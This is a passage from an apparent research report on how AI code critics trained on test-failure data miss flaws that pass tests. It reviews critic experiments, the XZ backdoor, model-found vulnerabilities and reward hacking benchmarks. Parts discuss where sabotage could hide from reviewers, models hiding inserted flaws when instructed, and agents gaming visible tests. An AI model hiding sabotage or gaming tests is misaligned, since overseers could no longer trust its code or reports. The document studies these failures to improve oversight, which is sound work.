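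Other evidence doesn't depend on opinions of the code. Mäntylä and Lassenius describe two experiments in which programmers worked on pairs of systems that did the same thing but differed in structure. In one, adding features to the worse-structured system took 28% longer and fixing errors took 36% longer. In the other, changes to the requirements took 36% longer and fixing errors took 28% longer.

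Even if many maintainability flaws are real, rewarding a critic for finding them could teach it to nitpick. Almost any program has a name that could be clearer, so a critic rewarded for each valid comment would do well by making many trivial ones. McAleese and colleagues measured nitpicks in CriticGPT for much the same reason. *From Code Review to Code Critique* found that AI reviewers already gave too much weight to lower-priority concerns. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) describes a similar weakness in reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. In 109 of 139 cases with both AI and human reviews, the AI missed at least one substantive concern that a person caught. Concerns about whether an instruction was trivial or went too far came almost entirely from people.

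However, developers do not seem to dismiss maintainability comments more readily than others. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined how developers responded to CodeRabbit, an automated reviewer. About 76% of CodeRabbit's reviews concerned functional problems, and developers rejected 56.2% of these. The other 24% concerned evolvability, and developers rejected 56.7% of those. Both rates are high, which suggests a problem with the quality of CodeRabbit's reviews in general more than with one subject.

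A developer could reduce a critic's incentive to nitpick by leaving simple matters to other tools, so that the critic needs no reward for finding them. Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe, in *Concerns identified in code review*, classified 417 concerns that reviewers raised in seven open-source Java projects. Existing code checkers could have detected 22% of them accurately, and simple new rules could have detected another 16%. The remaining 62% needed at least some human judgement, such as deciding whether a comment explains enough, so the training signal for these would have to come from people or from a model that imitates them.

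### Flaws that make other flaws harder to find

Bad indentation matters little for oversight because a formatting tool can fix it in a second. Poor structure matters more if it hides a bug or a security hole from the next reviewer. A reviewer checking a 240-line function has to keep track of many conditions at once. When an access rule is copied ten times, the reviewer may read the first copy carefully and assume that the others match, which would also make the tenth copy a good place to hide sabotage.

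Bacchelli and Bird's findings make this plausible. Their interviewees said the main difficulty in reviewing was understanding the change, and the programmers they surveyed said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. Of those surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know a file give different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. Unfamiliar code is not necessarily tangled, but when an agent has written most of a program, there may be no person who knows it well, and tangled code takes longer to learn.

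Changes to error handling could also weaken oversight. If a program returns an empty value where it used to raise an error, a later bug that would have caused a crash may go unnoticed. A reviewer might see the change as a minor question of style, but it would make a pipeline that depends on visible failures less likely to capture such bugs, even though nobody changed the tests.

Reviewers seem to spend more effort on AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could come from tangled code, more bugs or less trust, and they don't show whether reviewers missed more problems.

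To isolate the effect of structure, researchers could write two versions of a program that behave identically, one clean and one tangled, put the same security hole in both, and count how many reviewers find it in each. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) offers a model for this experiment. It compares pull requests that mix several changes with ones that keep them separate, and records the defects reviewers find, their false alarms and how well they understand the change. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) is an observational study of reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that missed vulnerabilities, and it includes the complexity of the file among the possible reasons. None of the studies of model-written code described above makes either comparison. Researchers have measured that poor structure slows later work, while weaker oversight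 is a plausible further harm.

The answer may also depend on who reads the code. METR's 2025 study raises the possibility that documentation and code quality will matter less once AI systems do most of the engineering, though METR thinks this somewhat unlikely. An AI critic may be able to follow a function that would exhaust a person. But if it reports a flaw on line 180, someone still has to understand the function to decide whether the report is true.

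## Experiments on how critics handle flaws unlike their training data

The third step in the argument is that a critic trained on execution-mined data misses the flaws that the data left out. To test this directly, researchers would train two critics from the same starting model, one on programs that failed tests and the other on a wider range of flaws, and count the latent flaws each reports. Existing experiments cover parts of this test. Researchers have varied the bugs a critic trains on without using mined bugs, and they have trained critics on test results without checking whether the critics catch flaws that tests miss.

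### Training on one kind of bug and testing on another

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a 2024 model far behind current ones, mostly on inserted bugs. Contractors ranked several critiques of each program, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the second model scored highly. The researchers then tested CriticGPT on new inserted bugs and on the natural bugs that earlier raters had reported.

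Some of what CriticGPT learned carried over to the natural bugs. On these, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it was more accurate and more thorough than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

But on natural bugs, CriticGPT's critiques could be less complete than those of the full version of ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues observed that it "learns to omit many types of error" that were rare among the inserted bugs. The third link predicts this, although the training bugs were inserted rather than mined. The researchers mention two other possible causes of the incompleteness: CriticGPT had become more cautious about making false claims, and it had received less training than ChatGPT.

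People had already caught all of these natural bugs, but one experiment included mistakes that a person had missed. The researchers ran CriticGPT on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When a critique raised a problem, they asked people to review the answer using the critique. In 24% of cases, the reviewers agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without critiques rated only 6% of them similarly poorly.

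The comparison probably overstates CriticGPT's performance. The 24% appears to cover only answers in which it had raised a problem, whereas the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT had raised problems in half of the answers, the equivalent figure would be 12%. Still, a critic trained on inserted bugs in code found mistakes that people had overlooked, often in non-programming tasks.

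McAleese and colleagues tried training critics on natural mistakes alone, leaving out the inserted bugs and using only critiques of unmodified answers. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs when GPT-4 graded them. The researchers suspected that the labels were unreliable, since raters agreed less when they had no known bug to refer to. If so, training data that resembles the test data is of limited use unless people can label it reliably.

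Critiques from an early version of CriticGPT also did not significantly help contractors pick correct solutions to hard programming-contest problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a solution that had passed the tests and one that had failed, without running either. This was a severe test because the researchers had generated many solutions to find suitable pairs but let the critic write only one critique of each solution.

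Older and much smaller models allow a cleaner comparison. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) studied detectors for three narrow kinds of mistake: using the wrong variable, using the wrong operator and swapping two arguments. A detector trained on artificially inserted wrong variables was close to perfect on test cases made the same way. Replacing the inserted mistakes in the test with real ones from GitHub cut recall, the share of mistakes the detector found, by 56 percentage points, and precision, the share of its warnings that were right, by 7 points. Also adding correct code in realistic proportions reduced precision to 3%.

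They then trained the detectors in two phases. The first phase used inserted mistakes, with equal numbers of sound and faulty functions. In the second phase, sound functions greatly outnumbered faulty ones, as they do in practice, and the mistakes were either inserted or real. The table shows the detectors' results on real mistakes.

| Training | Wrong variable: precision | Wrong variable: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
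|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Second phase with inserted mistakes | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Second phase with real mistakes | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

This is the best available evidence for the third link, because the detectors with a second phase differ only in the source of the mistakes used in that phase. For wrong operators, using real mistakes raised recall from 5.9% to 44.0% and nearly doubled precision, so the higher recall did not come simply from giving more warnings.

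The order of training also mattered. When He and colleagues mixed the real mistakes with the far more numerous inserted ones in a single phase, precision for wrong variables was only 5.7%. A few latent flaws added to a large mined dataset could likewise have too little influence on training.

A detector can evidently learn to report poor code quality if its labels include it, even when researchers did not intend to teach this. The real wrong-operator mistakes in the training data included some breaches of Python convention, such as comparing a value with None using "==" instead of "is". The researchers read 100 of the detector's warnings on other projects and found that 80 concerned code quality and only 6 concerned bugs.

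These results may not hold for current critics. The detectors had learned far less about code than a modern language model, and each looked for one type of mistake. Their real bugs also came from records of repairs, not failed tests. The source of the training bugs can matter a great deal, but it may matter less for a model that has already learned what a security hole is.

### Critics trained on test results

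Cao and He trained a critic to predict test results. Given a random passing program and a random failing one, it scored the passing one higher 72.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% for an untrained model prompted to act as a critic. The trained critic was also better at naming the type of failure.

Cao and He trained a coder, a model that writes programs, together with this critic and compared it with a coder trained on test results alone. The table shows the share of 250 programming problems each coder still failed, by type of failure.

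| Type of failure | Tests alone | With the critic | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import or wrong interface | 9.7% | 6.4% | 34% |
| Error while running | 6.7% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Wrong type or numerical precision | 7.6% | 5.5% | 28% |
| Boundary or index error | 14.0% | 10.2% | 27% |
| Timeout | 6.1% | 4.7% | 23% |
| Faulty logic or algorithm | 18.3% | 15.1% | 17% |
| Other wrong output | 16.8% | 13.9% | 17% |

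These figures measure the coder's remaining mistakes, not the share of mistakes that the critic noticed. However, Cao and He report that the critic's comments were most reliable for the three types with the largest reductions. Missing imports and runtime errors usually stop a program with an error message. The reductions were smallest for wrong outputs and faulty algorithms, which have less obvious symptoms. Even among bugs that tests detect, the critic seems to help most with the obvious ones.

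Every type in the table is an observable failure, and there is no category for security or maintainability.

The method also limits the influence of a critic that disagrees with the tests. The coder writes several programs for each task and learns from a signal for each one:

signal = A + αρS

Here A measures how the program's test result compares with the others in the group, S measures the same for the critic's score, and α is fixed at 0.5. The factor ρ, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results. If the critic is unreliable, ρ is small and its scores have little effect on the coder.

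This is a sensible protection against a bad critic, but it can backfire with a good one. Suppose all the passing programs in a group are insecure, and the critic correctly scores them below the failing ones. Then ρ is negative, and so is S for the insecure programs. Their product is positive, so the coder gets an extra reward for writing the insecure programs.

Cao and He acknowledge that their method needs tests for every training task. They say that documentation and refactoring (improving the structure of code without changing its behaviour) would require another source of labels.

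Ruan and colleagues devoted 20% of a model's training to judging solutions and the rest to writing them. The reward for judging depended only on whether the model's final verdict, True or False, matched the label derived from the tests, not on its reasons. A critique that described a real security hole and concluded False would therefore receive no reward if the program had passed its tests.

This training raised the model's average score on four kinds of logic puzzle from 46.7% to 52.8%, compared with 48.8% for a model that had practised only writing code. But when the researchers had the model write ten solutions to each programming problem, judge each one 64 times and submit the one with the most True verdicts, its results did not improve. They point out that earlier studies also found models unreliable at judging their own finished answers. It is a little surprising that the training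 helped with logic puzzles but not with choosing among solutions, which is much closer to what the model had practised.

Neither Cao and He nor Ruan and colleagues tested whether their models notice security holes, needless slowness or poor structure in code that passes its tests, so their experiments cannot confirm or refute the third link.

*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the prediction of trained silence. It trained models to repair programs that each contained a single-line bug, and rewarded them only when the repaired program passed its tests. It then asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct. Training had made all three models more likely to treat correct code as buggy. The share of programs left unchanged fell from 30.6% to 19.3% for the smallest model, and from 36.6% to 30.7% and from 31.1% to 26.9% for the two larger ones.

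However, these models never saw a correct program in training, so they were never rewarded for leaving code alone, which is the reward that produces trained silence. Their results instead fit the risk that a model trained only on broken code will report faults in any code. The test-trained models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a bug must exist because the prompt asked them to fix one.

A model can be quick to edit without being good at finding latent flaws. After the test-trained models had worked on correct programs, between 11.4% and 17.8% of the programs failed their tests, down from 15.5% to 19.3% before training.

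Zhan and colleagues reduced the false alarms by adding a reward for changing only the lines that needed it. They identified those lines by testing parts of each edit against a known repair. The models then left 45.8% to 51.6% of the correct programs unchanged, although their training still contained no correct code. Both false alarms and silence thus seem to depend heavily on how developers design the reward.

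### Bugs that pass the visible tests

A program that passes one set of tests and fails another is a good stand-in for the flawed code that a mining pipeline would discard. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write two solutions to each of 540 short Python problems. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, 910 also passed a larger hidden set and 110 failed it. An auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, read the 110 faulty programs and a random 150 of the sound ones. It could see the task and the visible tests, and decided whether to block each program. Dong prompted the auditor to review code but did not train it.

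In a single reading, the auditor blocked 10.7% of the faulty programs. Over eight separate readings, it blocked 30.0% of the faulty programs and 16.0% of the sound ones at least once. At those rates, a team that checked every program blocked at least once would examine about 179 of the 1,020 and find bugs in 33.

Even a capable general model with no special training on test results can therefore miss most of these bugs. If a test-trained critic also missed most of them, that alone would not show that its training data was the cause. But general models are an imperfect baseline because, as Zhan and colleagues note, their training also commonly uses test results as a source of reward.

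Many of the misses may be due more to the tests than to the auditors. Three different models failed to catch 57 of the faulty programs in twenty readings. Two models classified these cases and agreed that in 44 of them, the task description did not specify what the hidden tests required. For example, a request for the most common word in a list might not say what to return when two words tie. In only two cases, the description was clear but the visible tests lacked the right input.

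Dong made this classification after seeing the results, and no person checked it. One of the two models was the AI agent that had run the study. Auditors could also still flag ambiguous bugs. The two models considered 68 of the 110 faulty programs ambiguous in this way, and 43 of those were flagged by at least one auditor when Dong added more models and readings.

Dong also added the missing rule to the task description for 32 of the programs. The auditor then identified the actual problem in 9 of them, compared with none under either the original description or an equally long placebo. In all nine, the added rule agreed with the hidden tests. But the nine cases came from only five problems, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

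Dou and colleagues found few failures caused by incomplete descriptions, but such descriptions seem to cause a much larger share of the bugs that remain after a program passes its visible tests.

The same auditor blocked 90 of 92 programs with inserted bugs and 11 of the 92 originals. Its rate on natural bugs was only 30.0%, but the two sets of bugs came from different problems, which could explain part of the gap. In McAleese and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, deliberately subtle inserted bugs were harder to catch than natural bugs that somebody had already noticed. How easy a set of bugs is to catch may depend more on how the bugs were selected than on whether they are natural.

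Dong's study of reported results shows what a model can add to automatic checks. It used 74 small scientific reports, each with a program, a log of its run and a file of results. Dong made one faulty copy of each. In 49 copies, the files disagreed with one another. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results file and the report.

Automatic checks that compared the files caught all 49 inconsistencies and none of the 25 consistent fabrications. The auditor read each copy four times and caught 23 of the 25, with sound reasoning in 21. It usually caught them by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000.

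Rerunning the programs also caught 70 of the 74 faults. The automatic checks failed because they tested whether the files agreed, not whether the numbers were right.

The auditor also objected to 12 of the 74 unaltered reports, but 8 of those objections identified real mistakes in Dong's materials. It did worse in a related study of data tables, where it missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which a simple program caught, and all 20 tables with one column's values shuffled.

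### Seeing a flaw and reporting it

A critic that doesn't report a flaw may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it and left it out. A developer can correct the omission of detected flaws by changing the critic's instructions or its threshold for reporting, but a failure to detect flaws probably requires different training data or a better model.

The auditor in Dong's study could evidently have caught some of the flaws it did not report. Dong added one sentence to its instructions, telling it to find what the visible tests did not cover. Over eight readings, the share of faulty programs it blocked rose from 30.0% to 60.9%, and the share of sound programs it blocked rose from 16.0% to 36.7%.

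Blocking a random quarter of the programs the auditor had previously let through would have produced as many extra false alarms, but it would have raised the auditor's recall only to about 47%. At least some of the extra objections therefore reflected real information about the code.

At the new rates, the auditor would block about 401 of the 1,020 programs but catch only 67 bugs, so about one block in six would be right, much as before. In a separate trial, the coder revised its programs once after the review, and the added sentence did not clearly increase the share that passed the hidden tests.

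The auditors also graded each finding as either a reason to block the program or only advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked only 4 of the 110 faulty programs, compared with 33 for GPT-5.6 Terra. But it commented on more of them (59.1% compared with 34.5%), so a test that counted only blocks would have left out most of the faulty programs it commented on. It also commented on more of the sound programs (34.0% compared with 19.3%). The models ran with different sampling settings, and a comment on a faulty program does not necessarily describe the actual bug.

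McAleese and colleagues got a similar effect by forcing CriticGPT to comment more. They made it start by quoting a passage of code, so it had to comment on that passage, and then chose among 28 candidate critiques by their predicted quality and number of comments. This made CriticGPT's critiques of natural bugs more complete than ChatGPT's, so CriticGPT had probably kept the ability to find some of the errors it had learned to omit. However, the longer critiques contained more nitpicks and invented problems.

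The form of a critic's answer also affects how much it reveals. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers that only predicted whether somebody had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics that wrote comments still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A single verdict, which is what Ruan and colleagues reward, can therefore understate what a similar model could find.

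Instructions can also make a critic block fewer programs. In another of Dong's studies, the auditor reviewed code for single steps of larger scientific problems. When the prompt presented the whole problem as the task, the auditor blocked 87.7% of the faulty programs and 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because a program did not solve the whole problem. When the prompt presented only the step as the task, those shares fell to 72.8% and 36.0%.

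A model's written reasoning may help to distinguish reluctance from inability. When examining correct code, one of Zhan and colleagues' precisely trained models considered 27.6 possible bugs per 1,000 words, compared with 4.7 before training, yet it left more of that code unchanged. The edits alone might have suggested that the model was considering fewer possible bugs, when it was considering more and rejecting them.

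### The dispute over transfer

The argument that critics miss flaws unlike those in their training data rests mainly on the incentives that train them to stay silent. CriticGPT's omissions and He and colleagues' detectors also show that models adapt to the particular bugs in their training data.

However, a critic may keep the security knowledge it had before this training. Cao and He leave the original model unchanged and train only a small set of added weights for 400 steps, though those weights could make the model less likely to use that knowledge.

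Skills can also generalize well beyond the training examples. Zhan and colleagues trained only on single-line bugs, but their method raised a medium-sized model's success on SWE-bench Verified from 25.9% to 32.7%, compared with 28.1% from training on test results alone. They also gave the medium-sized model's written reasoning to GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. The share of its edits that were necessary rose by 4.6 percentage points without any training, so what a model reads before it answers can change how carefully it works.

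Most of the evidence for transfer concerns skills that the reward never discouraged. A single-line bug and a bug spread over several files both make tests fail, so learning to repair one does not conflict with learning to repair the other. Training on code also did not penalize correct answers to logic puzzles. By contrast, the critic may have learned specifically to approve insecure programs that pass their tests.

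The evidence that critics miss unfamiliar flaws has a similar weakness. The detectors of He and colleagues had little general knowledge, and CriticGPT's omitted errors were rare in its training data rather than labeled as sound code. Neither experiment tested a knowledgeable model that was rewarded for approving flawed code.

Critics built from current models seem more likely to be reluctant to report unfamiliar flaws than blind to them. They have plenty of relevant knowledge, and changing their instructions greatly changes what they report. If so, a test-trained critic might approve an insecure program in an ordinary review but identify the vulnerability when asked about security. Reluctance would be less serious than blindness only for flaws that people know to ask about, and a saboteur could choose a flaw that they wouldn't think to ask about.

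Better-controlled experiments could settle much of this. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on how flaws in training data relate to flaws in the code that models write. It reports that few studies isolate one property of the data while keeping the model and other conditions the same.

Researchers could train three versions of one model as critics, using datasets of equal size. The first would train on mined bugs, with all test-passing code labeled as sound. The second would train on the same bugs but take its sound examples from code that experts had examined. The third would also train on confirmed latent flaws. All three would then review programs that pass their functional tests but fail security tests, as well as programs that pass both. If the first version missed more security flaws than the second, the labels on test-passing code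 would be the likely cause. If asking directly about security removed this difference, that would mean the first version could detect the flaws but did not report them unprompted.

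## Incidents in which serious flaws passed tests

Documented incidents show how much harm a latent flaw can do in software that people depend on, which experiments on critics don't. They also show which of the four steps from a flaw to a failed test did not happen: reaching the flawed code, producing a wrong state, carrying the error to the output, and detecting it with an oracle.

### A backdoor that slowed down logins

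XZ Utils is free file-compression software included in most Linux distributions. In February 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor through which the attacker could run any command on affected systems without logging in. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Jia Tan had contributed useful work for more than two years and become a maintainer.

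The xz backdoor was public for 33 days before Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered it. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, described two odd symptoms on a development version of Debian Linux. Remote logins used a lot of processor time, and Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, reported errors. Freund timed an attempt to log in under a username that didn't exist. It took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. The computer correctly refused the login both times, so a test that checked for a refusal would have passed, even with a time limit of one second.

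Freund found the security problem by accident. In *A backdoor in xz* (andresfreund, 2024), posted the same day, Freund described measuring small differences in speed, and wanted the computer to be otherwise idle. The processes that handle remote logins were surprisingly busy, although the attempts were failing immediately because of wrong usernames. A profiler, which records where a program spends its time, traced the work to the XZ library. Freund then remembered an odd Valgrind warning from automated tests of the Postgres database a few weeks earlier. Freund wrote that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences".

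The backdoor's harmful behaviour failed the first condition because it responded only to hidden commands from the attacker, so ordinary tests would never have triggered it. The slowdown failed the fourth condition. It occurred in every affected login, but login tests normally check who gets in, not how long a refusal takes.

Automated tools did give some warning. Red Hat's Linux distributions began to see Valgrind errors on 4 March. Four days later, Jia Tan published a supposed fix, which *Timeline of the xz open source attack* calls "a misdirection, but an effective one". The real fix came the next day in an updated backdoor. Because the errors appeared in one version and went away in the next, a mining pipeline that used Valgrind as its oracle could have recorded this as a bug and its repair, with the new backdoor in the "repaired" program.

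Users of Gentoo, another distribution, reported crashes on the day of the first release. The timeline attributes these to an ordinary bug, while Freund's report attributes some crashes to the backdoor. If the timeline is right, a pipeline that collected the Gentoo crashes would have added the sabotaged version to its dataset on the first day, but recorded the ordinary bug instead of the backdoor.

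The case also suggests that leaving slow code out of mined datasets may not be harmless. A half-second delay per login is a minor performance flaw, but it led Freund to a vulnerability that received the highest possible severity score. A critic trained to approve slow code that gives the right answer would be less likely to follow up a clue like this. But Freund found the slowdown by measuring a running system, and a critic that only read the code might have missed it whatever its training.

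A person or group created the XZ backdoor. When researchers instructed AI models to sabotage code in evaluations, the models sometimes hid the flaw from reviewers. This shows that models can hide sabotage, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

### Old flaws in heavily tested code

Accidental flaws can stay hidden for much longer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found in widely used software. One was in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses to process video.

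In the H.264 format, each frame of a video consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to, and uses the number 65,535 to mean that no slice owns the block yet. But a frame could have enough slices that one of them got this number. FFmpeg would then treat an empty position as part of the picture, write outside its memory, and crash.

A coding mistake made in FFmpeg in 2003 became a vulnerability when the code was restructured in 2010. It then remained for 16 years, although researchers routinely feed FFmpeg millions of random files to look for crashes. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had hit the faulty line five million times.

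The tests therefore met the first condition many times but never met the second, because ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame and the comparison with 65,535 gave the right answer. The last two conditions would have been easy to meet, since a file that triggers the flaw makes the program crash, which any crash detector would catch.

Anthropic does not explain how it counted the five million hits, and they may represent less testing than the number suggests. If the line runs once for every block of 16 by 16 pixels, a single high-definition frame hits it 8,160 times, and about 25 seconds of video would reach five million. If each hit instead came from a separate, randomly chosen file, five million files without a failure would imply, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one such file in 1.7 million triggers the flaw. Accidental failures would then be rare, but an attacker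 could still construct a file to trigger the flaw.

From 2003 to 2010, the mistake was in the code but was not yet a vulnerability. A careful reviewer could have objected to marking empty positions with a number that a slice might one day have, much as a reviewer might object to ten copies of the "/safedir" check, though in both cases the harm depends on a later change.

The FFmpeg flaw is better evidence of how long a flaw can last than of how much damage it can do. Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical, because an attacker could write only a few bytes and would probably struggle to exploit it. A 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system was far worse, because it let anyone on the internet take complete control of a computer running the system's file-sharing service.

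A 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, combined two mistakes. When another computer reported which data it had received, OpenBSD checked the end of the reported range but not the start. A bad start usually had the same effect as a valid one, so the error did not reach the output and the third condition was not met. The second mistake was in code that normal messages could not reach. Only an unusual value for the start could trigger both mistakes and crash the computer. Someone testing for either mistake alone would probably have concluded that it was harmless.

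### How crashes selected the new finds

A model found these vulnerabilities by reading code, but only those confirmed by running the code counted. In a typical attempt, the model read a file, suspected a vulnerability and ran the program to check. For memory errors, the check used AddressSanitizer, which detects when a program uses memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues had seen no false positives in FFmpeg with this check, and all 112 bugs that an earlier model had reported in the Firefox browser were real. They focused on memory errors for four reasons, one of which was that these errors are easy to check.

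The published examples are therefore also a selected sample. The model read the code instead of relying on random inputs, which greatly widened the range of flaws that could cause a failure, but most of the examples still had to end in a crash or something equally visible. The selection also depended on the model's initial ranking of files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and on a final agent that rejected reports of minor problems.

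Carlini and colleagues also looked for logic bugs, where code breaks the rules it should enforce without doing anything a tool can easily recognise as forbidden. For example, a login function might let users in without a password. The team reported finding many such bugs, including a way to bypass certificate checks in a cryptography library, but they no longer had a near-perfect way to confirm them.

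Later figures give a better idea of the mix. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had published 95 vulnerability records from this work, covering 91 separate findings. Each record has a type and a severity, which allows a rough count:

| Type of flaw | Findings | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 61 | 28 (46%) |
| Flaws that normally cause no crash | 25 | 18 (72%) |
| Other | 5 | 3 (60%) |

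The second row includes bypassed logins, forged signatures and database queries that an attacker can rewrite. It also includes two flaws in the website-building system Joomla that let users reach files outside the permitted directory. The "/safedir" function had the same kind of flaw.

Flaws that caused no crash made up about a quarter of these findings, and there is no sign that they were milder than the others. The sample is too small to show that they are generally worse, and it was far from random. The external firms that check the findings prioritize severe ones, and the details become public only after the confidentiality period ends.

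The same priorities affect the reported accuracy. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed as real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, and counts a finding as real even if it had already been reported or the maintainers do not intend to fix it. The rate could be much lower among the 31,590 unreviewed candidates.

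Other users have had more false alarms. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported a false-positive rate of about 30% at Palo Alto Networks, a security company that used three such models, though the rate fell as the company adapted the models to its own systems. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, counted one low-severity bug and several false positives. A developer training a critic on such findings would have accurate labels for memory errors but less certain labels for other flaws.

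These discoveries also bear on whether models that review code inherit the bias toward observable failures. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. So a model can become very good at finding latent flaws without a special dataset of them. If its training also rewarded passing tests, as is common, that did not stop it from finding flaws that tests miss.

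But these searches were more directed and extensive than ordinary code reviews. The prompt asked the model to find a security vulnerability, and the search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost almost $20,000. This fits the view that current models miss flaws more often because they don't search hard enough than because they can't recognize them. A critic that reads each change once, without a hint that something is wrong, could still miss flaws that the same model would find in a longer, targeted search.

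### Models that satisfy the tests without solving the task

The third kind of case falls between accident and sabotage. A model optimized to pass tests may write code that passes them without doing what the user asked, which researchers call reward hacking. The tests reach this code and get the right answers, so the second condition fails on every input they try. The code resembles the work of an author who knows the tests, even if no harm was intended.

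*SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking by giving coding agents a long programming task and two sets of tests. The agents can see the first set, which checks each feature on its own, but not the second, which checks features in combination. For example, if the task is to build a database, the visible tests might check selecting, joining and grouping records separately, while a hidden test might require all three in one query. The difference between the two pass rates is the reward hacking gap.

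Every model could pass all the visible tests on every task, but some hidden tests still failed. The gap between visible and hidden test results grew with task complexity and was larger for weaker models. A pipeline that mined the finished programs using the visible tests would collect no bugs and could label every program correct. This result had been predicted for a model that revises its code until the tests pass, and here it occurred with working agents on large tasks.

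However, the gap can reflect ordinary mistakes as well as gaming, since either can lead a program to pass visible tests and fail hidden ones (*Countdown-Code*, 2026). An agent might honestly try to build a database and get the combination of features wrong. *Countdown-Code* therefore uses a monitor to look for signs of cheating, and reports confirmed cases as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests. Dividing by all solutions would make a model that failed every test look perfectly honest.

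The distinction between honest mistakes and gaming matters less for training a critic than for judging a model's honesty, because the program is flawed and its label is wrong in either case. It matters more for predicting which flaws will remain, because better programming should reduce honest mistakes but may not reduce gaming.

The evidence on that point is mixed. *EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking in all three commercial coding agents it tested, even on problems with clear instructions, though it was far more common when the instructions were ambiguous. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as capability rose. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates on the ambiguous problems. *EvilGenie* could not rule out that stronger models game the tests just as often, but only on harder tasks. In *SpecBench*, the gap grew with complexity, which is consistent with that possibility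 because people will presumably give stronger models larger tasks.

Ambiguous instructions also contributed to many of the bugs that auditors missed in Dong's experiments. When the instructions don't make clear what a program should do, models seem more likely to write code that merely passes the tests, and a critic has less to check the code against.

### Why discovered cases cannot give a rate

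The XZ, FreeBSD and OpenBSD cases show that serious flaws can pass tests and stay in important software, which supports the first two links of the argument. They can't show how common such flaws are, because they include only flaws that someone found.

One known case of sabotage could mean that there are few cases and they are easy to discover, or that there are many and they are hard to discover, as with flaws in a mined dataset. Clumsy sabotage is probably more likely to be discovered. The XZ backdoor made logins take more than twice as long and set off a memory checker. An equally dangerous backdoor without these side effects would have been much less likely to be found.

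The length of time that known flaws stayed hidden is also misleading. The XZ backdoor lasted 33 days and the OpenBSD flaw 27 years, but these figures don't show that people usually find sabotage faster than accidental flaws. A backdoor planted in 1998 that nobody has found yet has no discovery date, so it can't be included in any average.

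## Trials of other ways to find and label flaws

The FFmpeg flaw stayed hidden because no ordinary video triggered it, though different inputs would have. The slowdown in XZ went unnoticed because no login test measured how long a refused login took, which a different oracle would have caught. So the bias looks at least partly repairable. A team could change its inputs or its oracle, or take labels from a source that doesn't depend on a failing run. But each alternative also misses some flaws, and few trials have gone as far as training a critic on the new labels.

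### Random inputs with better oracles

Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random inputs and records the ones that make it crash. The same setup works on hundreds of projects and tries inputs that no developer would think to write. Many of the flaws it exposes are memory errors, which are often security holes. Fuzzing misses any flaw that doesn't crash the program.

Models that search for vulnerabilities have the same limit when only flaws that cause a crash are counted. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. Anthropic had concentrated on memory errors because they are easy to confirm, as it did in its later search with Mythos Preview. Memory errors may also become less common. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) links the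 growing interest in logic bugs to the rise of languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors.

A fuzzer can catch wrong answers if somebody gives it an oracle. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) describes a bug in a Rust library for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The pattern ".abb|b" matches any character followed by "abb", or a single "b". An older version of the library searched "zabb" for this pattern and returned "b", although the whole of "zabb" matched. Nothing crashed, and another developer's general-purpose fuzzer, which had no oracle, missed the bug.

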